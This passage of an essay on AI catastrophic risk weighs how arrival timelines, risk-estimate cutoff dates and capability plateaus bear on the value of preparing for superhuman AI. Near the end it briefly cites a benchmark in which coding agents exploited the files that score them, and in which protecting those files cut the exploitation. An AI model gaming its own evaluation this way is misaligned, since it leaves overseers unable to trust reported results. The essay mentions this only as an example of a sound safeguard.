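How much a revised arrival date should change a risk estimate depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. If the risk halves every ten years, arrival one year earlier raises a 30% risk only to about 32%, and the AI Futures Project's recent revision hardly matters. If it halves every year, arrival one year earlier raises the risk from 30% to 60%. The project treats its revision as urgent partly because it thinks companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. The last years before such systems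 arrive may also be unusually valuable, because researchers can then study systems much more like the dangerous ones. Carlsmith makes the related point that timelines affect how much evidence today's systems provide about future risks.

When a risk estimate stops at a fixed date, delaying superintelligence past that date can lower the estimate as much as a permanent plateau would. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070 and the FRI's at 2100. If superintelligence arrived in 2110 instead of 2090, it would add nothing to the risk by 2100, just as if it never arrived. But people in 2110 would face the same danger, reduced only by whatever they had learned in the meantime. The skeptics' forecasts in the FRI study roughly fit this pattern, with a tiny chance of catastrophe this century and a large chance of something terrible over the next thousand years.

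### Preparing for a ceiling that may not exist

Someone who expects AI capabilities to plateau can still have good reason to prepare for more capable AI. Suppose they give an 85% chance to a plateau near today's level, 10% to expert level and 5% to something far beyond. With the rising risks from the first table, their total risk is 0.85% + 0.5% + 1.5%, or about 2.9%. More than half of that comes from the least likely outcome, AI far beyond expert level. If preparation could cut the risk at that level from 30% to 20%, the total would fall by half a percentage point.

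It may not be possible to wait and see whether AI capabilities will plateau. An S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential until fairly near its ceiling, and research that takes ten years has to start before anyone knows whether it will be needed. Preparing unnecessarily would waste money and talent, but that is a smaller mistake than failing to prepare for a superintelligence that does arrive, which may be impossible to correct.

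An obvious objection is that the same reasoning would support preparing for every disaster anyone can imagine, since a large enough loss seems to justify almost any expense, even if its probability is tiny. Suppose the plateau believer gave the highest level a chance of 0.05% instead of 5%. Preparation would then reduce the total risk by only 0.005 percentage points. If losing civilisation counts as losing a century of world output, that reduction would still be worth about two days of world output.

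If preparing reduces the risk by only 0.005 percentage points, side effects could cancel the benefit. Preparation might do lasting harm, for instance by giving a few governments control of all advanced computing, and a 0.005-point chance of an equally bad result would be enough to offset the gain. Nobody can estimate such small chances, so nobody could tell whether preparing did more good than harm. If preparing reduced the risk by half a point, the harm would have to be a hundred times more likely to cancel the benefit. The case for preparing is therefore much stronger when evidence supports the probability estimate and the measures are unlikely to do damage. AI capability kept rising through September 2026, so it seems hard to justify putting the chance of AI far more capable than people as low as 0.05%, though that alone doesn't settle how dangerous such AI would be.

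Even the skeptics in the FRI study tended to call their own forecasts worryingly high. One thought policymakers should respond the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of a disaster killing 60% of humanity, because both are far too high. This argument is reasonable for deciding whether to act, but less so for deciding how much to sacrifice, because halving a 25% risk does 25 times as much good as halving a 1% risk.

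A single probability may also suggest more knowledge than anyone has. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness, and recommends stating what the evidence supports separately from what it leaves possible. In its example, one side of a die definitely has a star and three more might have one, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Similarly, someone who can't choose between forecasts A and B, but accepts that risk rises with capability, could say that the risk is between 8% and 19.6%. This range reflects what they know better than its midpoint would. But anyone who always prepares for the top of the range has the same problem of proving too much, because the top includes everything that nobody has ruled out.

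Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes there is plenty of time, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. Similarly, a plan made without knowing how capable AI will become should not rely on a single forecast. Protecting the files that score a coding agent, for example, cut exploitation sharply in Thaman's benchmark and would be worth doing even if AI never improved again. A lasting halt to training is much harder to justify to someone who expects a plateau, because nearly all of its benefit depends on AI continuing to improve.
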